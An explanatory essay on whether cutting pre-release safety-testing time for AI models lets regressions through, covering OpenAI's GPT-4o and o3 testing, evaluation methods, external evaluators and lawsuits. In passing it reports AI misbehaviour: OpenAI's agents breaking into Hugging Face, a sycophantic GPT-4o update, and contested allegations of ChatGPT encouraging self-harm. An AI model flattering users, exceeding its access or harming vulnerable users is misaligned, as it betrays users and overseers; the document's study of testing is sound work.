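# Shortened safety testing before AI model releases as a cause of regressions

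## What a testing window is and what counts as a regression

Companies that build large AI models test each new version before release to learn how useful it is and what harm it could do. The testing window is the time testers have with a model before its release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had cut this window from six months for GPT-4 to days for a newer model, o3, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Critics fear that hurried testing misses regressions, which are cases where a new version behaves worse than the old one. Developers answer that automation has made testing faster without making it worse. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms. "Time spent testing" can mean at least three different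 things, and testers can miss a failure for reasons that have little to do with time.

### From a trained candidate to a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company built an update to ChatGPT that spring. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They train it on examples of good answers, then have it write its own answers, score these, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI tests many small changes to this process separately, then combines them into one updated model, the candidate for launch. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from any point in its training. The candidate is also a checkpoint, and when engineers train it further in response to a test, a newer checkpoint replaces it.

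The candidate then goes through several kinds of check. An evaluation is a test with set tasks and a rule for judging the answers. An offline evaluation uses stored tasks and involves no customers. OpenAI runs offline evaluations for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and uses the scores to estimate how useful people will find the model. In an automated evaluation, software runs and scores the test without a person reading each answer. Company experts also talk to each new model in sessions they call "vibe checks", hoping to catch problems that don't show up in the scores.

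*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its specific capabilities. OpenAI uses the term more widely, to include tests of whether its most advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These tests depend on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability. OpenAI also counts red teaming as a safety evaluation. In red teaming, people or software deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, and the testers come from both inside and outside the company.

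Only some of these tests could block a launch, and in May 2025 those dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but it used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. It promised in the same post to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

Once a candidate model has passed the safety checks, OpenAI tries it on a small number of real users in an A/B test, which shows two versions to different groups of people and compares how they respond. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the model. According to OpenAI (2024), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations, company leaders make the final decision, and the board oversees the process. Under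 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders may approve or reject the group's recommendations.

The process has since become more elaborate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published after the company's own AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. However, the 2025 description is more accurate for most of the releases in dispute.

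Outside organisations, known as external evaluators, also test many models. They include METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of external testing: independent evaluations in which outsiders apply their own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on realistic problems from their field. OpenAI gives the independent evaluators early checkpoints, sometimes with safeguards removed, and reserves the right to approve what they publish. It then summarises their findings in the system card, the developer's public report on a model's testing, limits and safeguards (some companies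 call it a model card). The system card for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 27 February 2025, the day the model launched.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, work inside the company. The groups can access checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months, and objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. These first assessments focus on training and internal use, so the four months are not a testing window for any one launch.

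### Three ways to count the days

Suppose a developer sends outside testers a first checkpoint on 1 June. The testers are also busy with another company's model, so they spend eight days on this one. The developer keeps training, finishes the final version on 25 June, and launches on 29 June. Three people could accurately describe the testing window in three different ways.

| What the figure counts | How to count it | Result in the example |
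|---|---|---|
| Days of access | From the first checkpoint that testers receive to the launch | 28 days |
| Days of work | Only the days on which testers worked on the model | 8 days |
| Days from final checkpoint to launch | From the end of training to the launch | 4 days |

The developer's press office will probably prefer the 28-day figure, and a critic will prefer the four-day one. Even the middle figure of eight days doesn't account for the number of testers, and two testers do twice as much work in that time as one.

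METR, for example, reported that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an unofficial compilation by miclchen, quotes METR as saying that the evaluation took three weeks. It dates the first checkpoint to 10 July 2025, the preliminary results to 1 August and the release to 7 August. Those dates fit both durations, since the preliminary results came 22 days after the first checkpoint and the release came 28 days after it. Neither duration shows when OpenAI finished the version that the public received.

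That last gap is common. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week before the model's release. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that red teamers had used snapshots of GPT-4o, from different stages of training, "for several months before deployment". OpenAI did not say there how long they had the final version.

Different measures of testing time can move in opposite directions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They favour longer windows but concede that a model may change so much in those 20 days that evaluators end up testing something too different from what the company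 deploys. They also assume that staffing stays constant, so that more days of access bring more hours of expert work. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not hold for a small organisation testing three models at once.

A rule that sets a minimum testing period has to specify when the period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory wait before a developer may use a new model internally, and notes that the wait could start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that sufficiently resembles the deployed model. In the version annawang prefers, the wait is tied to one exact checkpoint and starts when the developer files a hash of it (a short fingerprint of the model's weights) with an auditor.

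### What counts as a regression

A regression occurs when a newer model or update does worse than its predecessor at something the predecessor did acceptably, or when a failure that engineers had already fixed returns. A fault that both versions share is not a regression, however serious, and neither is a failure at a task that no earlier model could attempt. Regressions arise easily because training changes many behaviours at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams working without evaluations can fall into a loop in which "fixing one failure creates others".

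Defining a regression requires a measure for comparing a model with its predecessor. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. A model can therefore improve on every published test and still get worse at something nobody measured.

Regressions differ in what the developer knew at launch. In some cases nobody noticed the failure, and in others a tester noticed it but the developer went ahead anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model markedly sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), falls between these two, because some expert testers felt that something was slightly off but did not name the problem. In a third kind of case, the developer measures a decline, discloses it in the system card and accepts it, perhaps because the new model is better in other ways.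 This can easily happen when the developer records a test's results but does not let them block a launch.

Whether more testing time would help depends on what people already know about the problem. More days might expose a failure that nobody had noticed, or let a tester turn a vague worry into a measurement that is harder to dismiss. Further testing is not needed to find a decline that the developer has already measured and accepted.

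### How testers catch a regression

Testers stop a regression before launch only if five things happen:

1. A suitable test exists. Somebody has thought of the failure, or of something close to it, and has a way to detect it.
2. Testers run the test on the right version, meaning the one that users will get or one that behaves the same way.
3. They have time to finish it, repeat runs included.
4. They understand the result.
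5. The result changes the decision, so that the developer repairs the model, delays it or drops it.

A shorter window mainly reduces evaluators' chances of finishing their tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that external evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot adapt their methods or repeat tests that failed to run. They base this on published reports and discussions with experts, not on a comparison of findings from short and long access to the same model. METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, includes a small example of an unfinished test. METR wanted to know whether the model would do better inside different supporting software, but could not complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. It attributed this to infrastructure problems, so extra days would have helped only if METR could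 have used them to fix those problems.

Understanding a result takes time as well, since people have to read what the model did. In the same evaluation METR's staff went through many failed runs by hand, using runs from an earlier checkpoint, and found that some of the tasks were themselves broken. Their main measure was the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Without seven faulty tasks, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The older GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes, gained the same 28 per cent or so. Had METR corrected only the older model's score, GPT-5 would have come out at about 2 hours 55 minutes, ahead of its successor, and a reader would have seen a regression that was not there. (The margins of error are far wider than any of these gaps, which is a further reason for caution.)

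A longer testing window does not solve every problem of interpretation. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its measurement still depended heavily on how it judged the runs. OpenAI notes that results can also depend on the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test. A model may complete a task with a harness that retries failed actions but never complete it with a simpler one. Testers who choose the wrong harness can therefore miss the behaviour no matter how long they test.

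Whether a shorter window makes it harder to test the right version depends on which part of the window is cut. If a developer cuts only the early weeks, testers lose time to practice and prepare but can still examine the version users will get. If the developer cuts the time between the final checkpoint and launch, regressions from the last round of training may go untested, however long testers had with earlier versions. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and cautioned that an updated version might give different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Testing earlier checkpoints can still help with later ones. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built new evaluations from weaknesses that red teamers had found in earlier checkpoints and used them to understand later ones.

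Whether a suitable test exists depends mostly on work done before the window opens. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests built on single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A longer window won't close that gap unless somebody uses the time to build a better test. In a short window, a tester who grows suspicious halfway through has no time to design a test for the suspicion. More time also does little to answer questions outside the evaluators' remit. METR examined whether GPT-5, or models developed a little further from it, could pose certain catastrophic risks, and did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse. Another month on the same questions would have taught METR little about whether GPT-5 flattered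 its users.

Whether a test result changes the release decision depends on which tests can block a launch and whether leaders will accept a delay, not directly on the length of the window. Leaders sometimes do accept a delay, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a bad result is harder to act on two days before an announced launch than a month earlier because of release pressure, meaning anything that gives a developer a reason not to delay, such as a fixed date or a rival's launch. Release pressure can also shorten the window and make managers less willing to listen to testers' findings. So if regressions turned out to follow short windows, that pattern alone would not show that the lost testing time caused them.

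## The case that shortened testing lets failures through

The claim that hurried testing lets failures through rests mainly on two newspaper reports about OpenAI, from July 2024 and April 2025. Families who have sued the company over ChatGPT make the same claim in court. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, so it matters what each was able to see.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had set, and that employees had complained. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said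 one source, who complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

The *Post* based this on three anonymous people "familiar with the matter" who feared retaliation. The article doesn't describe their jobs, although the "we" suggests that the person quoted worked at OpenAI. Insiders could know when the invitations went out, how long the tests ran and whether colleagues objected. But the *Post* quoted none of the three as saying that the tests had missed anything. It reported that employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

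A fourth anonymous source, a representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that the team had completed the evaluations in one week. But he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". His admission carries weight because he was otherwise defending the company.

He also explained how the team had coped. It began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April the representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already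 tested.

The week of testing therefore covers one set of tests on a late version of the model. It excludes the dry runs and the months in which red teamers had earlier snapshots. Such preparation saves time on logistics, but it can't give testers time to investigate a surprising result. The fallback plan would have helped only if somebody had recognised an alarming result within the week.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". He also "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", according to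 The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Leike was writing about the company's priorities in general, and Saunders had left in February, three months before the launch, so neither was describing the GPT-4o tests. Saunders's testimony still suggests that the week of GPT-4o testing was not an isolated lapse.

### Days for o3

Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI cut testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. She had eight sources familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Both OpenAI's staff and outside groups had less time, and some o3 testers had less than a week, a figure that City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also gave. One person testing o3 told the *Financial Times* that safety testing had been more thorough when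 the technology mattered less, and called the new approach "a recipe for disaster".

Eight sources are good evidence of a general change, but weaker evidence about any one model. An outside tester knows how long their own access lasted but cannot see what testing OpenAI's staff or other outside groups did. Only some testers of o3 had "less than a week."

The most important testimony in the article came from a GPT-4 tester, who said that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Testing that lasted only a few days would have ended long before then. This is the closest either report comes to direct evidence that long testing finds problems that short testing misses.

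However, the *Financial Times* did not name these capabilities or explain why testers took two months to find them. The testers may have needed that long to learn how to draw them out of the model, in which case they did need the time. But they may also have been working part-time, or OpenAI may have sent them a newer checkpoint that could do things the earlier one could not. Testers may also find such capabilities much faster in the next model, because they will know what to look for.

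The newspaper's sources had two further complaints. One was that OpenAI had not properly kept a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow body of material. For example, testers who wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible would collect specialist virology data, train the model on it and then test it. Without this step, they may underestimate what a determined user could achieve.

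OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, the sources said, and with an older, less capable model. The Decoder pointed out that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gave no such results for o3-mini or other newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that leaving out such tests could mean that AI companies were "underestimating the worst risks of their models". But besides time, these tests need outside experts, special data, engineers and computing power. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that they were expensive, so a longer testing period would not be enough unless the company also paid for them.

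The other complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model "different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

### How competition could lead to missed failures

The testimony suggests an argument linking competition to missed failures, though neither newspaper set it out in full. The argument has six steps, with less evidence for the later ones.

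| Step | What the witnesses reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals make delay costly | *Financial Times* sources blamed competition with Meta, Google, xAI and others | Documented, as testimony about motive |
| 2. Leaders set a launch date before the results are in | OpenAI issued party invitations before testing GPT-4o | Documented for GPT-4o; the date for o3 could still change |
| 3. Testers get whatever time is left | One week for GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests; less than a week for some o3 testers | Documented |
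| 4. Testers drop tests or run shallower ones | *Financial Times* sources said that testing had become less thorough; the preparedness representative said that his team finished its tests | Documented in general, disputed for GPT-4o |
| 5. A failure escapes that longer testing would have found | The GPT-4 tester recalled discoveries made after two months | Inferred |
| 6. The developer would have acted on the finding | Leaders agreed a fallback plan for GPT-4o | Inferred |

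With its argument about automation, OpenAI disputes the fourth step more widely.

The fifth step is the crucial one, and neither newspaper identified a failure in GPT-4o or o3 that testers missed for lack of time. The article on o3 could hardly have done so, because it appeared before the model was released. Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that outsiders have little means of finding out about such failures. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the *Post* that "we have no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies faithfully. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *Financial Times* that no regulation required companies to keep the public informed about frightening capabilities. If they are right, the public would hear about few missed failures even if there were many. That is a good reason to worry,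 but it doesn't show that shortened testing let any particular failure through.

The sixth step is hard to judge from outside. The fallback plan suggests that OpenAI's leaders were prepared to change what they launched, even if they would not move the launch date. They also held back GPT-4o's voice feature for more safety work, so the date did not apply to every part of the product. But the Safety Advisory Group had little time to study the results, which made it more likely that an ambiguous warning would not be acted on.

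### From dangerous capabilities to regressions

Most of these witnesses feared that a new model would be too good at something, such as designing a weapon. A regression is a decline, so their testimony doesn't apply to regressions without further assumptions.

The hurry probably also affected tests of everyday behaviour, since every team faced the same launch date, but no witness in the *Post* article said so. The article's figure of one week applies to the preparedness team. OpenAI also had an older division that dealt with more concrete harms, such as racial bias and misinformation, and the article doesn't mention how long that division had.

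To find a regression, testers also need the old model's results on the same test, whereas a team looking for dangerous capabilities can check whether the new model alone exceeds some threshold. If the developer has kept its old tests, software can rerun many of them quickly, so a short testing period may do little harm. Time matters more when a decline appears only in long conversations that people have to read.

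Finally, testers have to think to look for a failure. GPT-4's testers had a fair idea of which failures they feared, and they still took two months to find some of them. A regression can appear in a task that nobody worries about because the old model did it well. Extra weeks of open-ended use might still reveal it.

The complaint about checkpoints applies most directly to regressions, because training after the tests can make any behaviour worse. For regressions, it may be the most serious charge in the *Financial Times* article, even though it concerns which version people tested rather than how long they had.

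### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The lawsuits allege that hurried testing led to harm to users. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. They said in their original complaint that Altman brought the model's launch forward to compete with Google, and that doing so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing".

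Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives a fuller version. The lawyers allege that in spring 2024 Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. They say that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. When safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, he allegedly overruled them personally.

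No court has yet established any of this, and part of it comes from the press. The lawyers attribute the compressed schedule to "reports" and repeat the *Post*'s quotation about the party. The *Post*, however, did not say how long the tests would otherwise have taken or report that Altman overruled anyone. The lawyers say he did, but cite no document or witness in that passage. They also write that the rushed launch triggered an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers, and they list Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, first. According to the *Post*, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's reinstatement the previous November.

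Plaintiffs in later suits make similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) allege, in almost identical words, that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week, and both quote the same anonymous remark about the party. In Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), a man who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". The number of lawsuits is weak evidence about testing time, since the plaintiffs appear to rely largely on the same few witnesses.

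The Raines describe something close to a regression. From July 2022, they say, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes self-harm. Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the company replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec, which required the assistant to let distressed users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". It would be a regression if earlier models handled such conversations acceptably and GPT-4o did not, but the lawyers compare two sets of written rules, not the behaviour of two models on the same test.

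The lawyers also say that OpenAI made the change on purpose, and they call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about testing, because if OpenAI wanted the model to stay in these conversations, longer testing might only have confirmed that it did. The lawyers try to connect the two claims by alleging that the hurry forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules, which required the model to refuse requests about suicide but also to assume good intentions and not ask what users meant. A slower review might well have caught such a contradiction. In that case, the shortened schedule would have mattered because it left too little time to draft and check the rules.

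The lawyers' best evidence about the tests themselves comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. In one test of requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent when testers asked a single question and 73.5 per cent when the test ran over several turns of conversation. The gap shows how an easy test can hide a serious weakness, but it is not a regression, because both scores are for GPT-4o. The lawyers infer from the system card that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. They do not show whether OpenAI lacked the time to test longer conversations or had not yet built such a test. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI found the weakness during the hurried tests and launched anyway, in which case the problem would be the decision to launch.

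OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had misused the product and worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI's public statement on the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not discuss how long the company tested GPT-4o.

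In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut continue alongside a related state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both decisions were procedural, and neither judge ruled on whether OpenAI had tested too little. New suits were still arriving in October 2026, including one from the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died after GPT-4o allegedly coached her to stop taking her medication. That case joins the coordinated proceedings, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient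 off Medication* describes its allegations as unproven and contested.

Even a verdict for the Raines might not settle whether a week of testing was enough, because two of their claims rest on strict product liability. According to their lawyers, California law treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury could find GPT-4o defective on either ground without deciding whether OpenAI tested it for long enough. The length of testing matters more to the family's negligence claims, which depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

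## The case that testing time is not the cause

Two groups doubt that short testing explains why failures reach the public. Developers, especially OpenAI, say they now test faster without testing less. Some independent researchers think people pay too much attention to the days before a launch, because a model can do harm before release and many regressions have causes that extra days would not remove. These researchers are not defending the developers, and someone who agrees with them can still complain of having too little time with new models.

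### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI first had to defend the speed of its safety testing with GPT-4o. The member of the preparedness team who admitted that the timing was "squeezed" also said that one week had been enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the *Washington Post* that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its staff. The team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again", and Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

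These statements are consistent, since a team can finish all its tests in an exhausting week. If the team member is right, OpenAI didn't skip any tests on its own list for GPT-4o, though critics can still argue that the list was too short.

Nine months later OpenAI no longer expressed regret about its speed. When the *Financial Times* reported that some o3 testers had less than a week, the company replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. This is a small concession, because balancing the two usually means giving up some of each. OpenAI also said that no standard requires the missing tests of fine-tuned models, and that it follows best practice and publishes what it does.

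OpenAI also replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. That may well be true of dangerous capabilities, because a little extra training is unlikely to teach a model much virology. It is less reassuring about regressions, because late training can change a model's tone or willingness to refuse, and two versions with almost the same average score can treat one kind of user very differently. OpenAI could support its claim by running its automated tests on both versions and publishing every difference.

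### What automation covers

OpenAI explained its approach more fully in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, the day before it released o3. It said that advances in reasoning had allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up with this "faster cadence", it had built a growing set of automated evaluations, while experts still carried out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

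The framework screens models in two stages. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, which measure proxies for a dangerous ability. For biological weapons, one proxy is whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest danger. If a model stays below that score, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can request a deep dive, which might involve expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

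This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. Hospitals similarly give many people a cheap test and keep the expensive one for those with worrying results. Automation also suits the search for regressions because software can repeat old tests on every checkpoint, which human testers could rarely do.

The danger is that a model passes the quick test when it should have failed. A low score gives the group little reason to request the deep dive that would expose the mistake. OpenAI accepts that any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on what it can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most it could do, and finding that out usually requires longer, more inventive elicitation.

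If GPT-4's six months, about 180 days, consisted entirely of testing, and o3's testing took seven days, automation would have had to replace at least 96 per cent of the work people did on GPT-4, even if the software worked instantly. That is hard to believe of work that included expert red teaming. But OpenAI may have spent much of the six months inventing tests that it could reuse, and it may have assigned more people to o3 or moved some work to earlier checkpoints. Faster tests would let OpenAI run the same tests in fewer days, but they don't show that it kept all of them.

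OpenAI narrowed its commitments in at least one respect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall to see the update, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The framework still suggests fine-tuning a model for testing if OpenAI will release its weights, which would let anyone retrain it. Dropping a test shortens the schedule, as automating it does, so outsiders who know only the number of days can't tell which happened.

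The framework also covers few regressions. OpenAI designed it for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. An update that only made ChatGPT worse at helping a distressed user would not qualify. In the passage on automation, OpenAI is therefore defending the speed of its tests for catastrophic abilities, which does not show how fast it can safely test everyday behaviour.

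### When a rival releases first

In the same framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere.

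Critics saw this as an invitation for developers to compete by taking more risks. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The condition about stronger safeguards limits such a race, because OpenAI could not lower its safeguards to its rival's level. However, if every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful developer's safeguards would set the minimum for the rest.

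The clause does not permit shorter testing, and the body of the framework sets no minimum testing time that a rival's launch could shorten. But the clause does show that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safety decisions. In late 2026 the company went further and called for shared safety rules so that competition would not push developers to take too much risk, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under these rules, developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. OpenAI thus came close to accepting the critics' premise that delay puts a company at a disadvantage to its rivals, though not their conclusion that its tests suffered.

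Both the clause and the passage on automation appear to still be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its compliance with Californian and European law, but described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the company announced it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not seem to have published a replacement by early December. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and divided its work among other teams. The company denied this, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted in an update.

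### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer that lacks time to determine whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on websites, as "High" in biological capability and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It did the same a year later with Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

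In the Astra case, OpenAI added protections before it had reached a firm finding about the model's cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, the extra protection would have come 25 days later.

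That is a good argument against judging a developer only by how long it tested before making a decision. But precaution did not make Astra's development faster. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters it would expand testing and slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards, which were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring.

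Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies agreed that safeguards mattered most, but OpenAI needed time to put its own in place.

Precaution works best when a developer already suspects a particular danger and knows how to contain it. A developer worried about biological weapons can block certain topics, monitor conversations and restrict access. Regressions are often unexpected, so nobody knows which safeguard to apply. The nearest equivalent is to keep the old version in service until the new one has proved reliable, which in effect delays the release. Safeguards also need tests of their own, although OpenAI expects to reuse most of them from one release to the next.

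### Staged release and withdrawal

Developers can also limit the damage from a missed failure by releasing a model to a few people first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It first gave the model to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access over several weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

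The best argument for staged release is statistical. If each conversation carries the same independent risk *p* of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Testing for ten times as long raises that chance to about 63 per cent. If users hold 100,000 conversations after a release, the failure is almost certain to occur, perhaps within hours. For rare failures, a small public trial can therefore be far more informative than another month of laboratory testing.

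A failure can occur without anyone reporting it. Users notice when a coding assistant stops producing working code, and the developer can restore the old model with little lasting damage. They are less likely to complain about a model that flatters them, and someone in a mental health crisis may not recognize that the model is responding badly. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but that couldn't undo anything users had already done on its advice. The choice of early users also matters. Vetted security professionals are less likely to misuse GPT-6 Cyber, but testing an ordinary chatbot on them would reveal little about how it treats teenagers.

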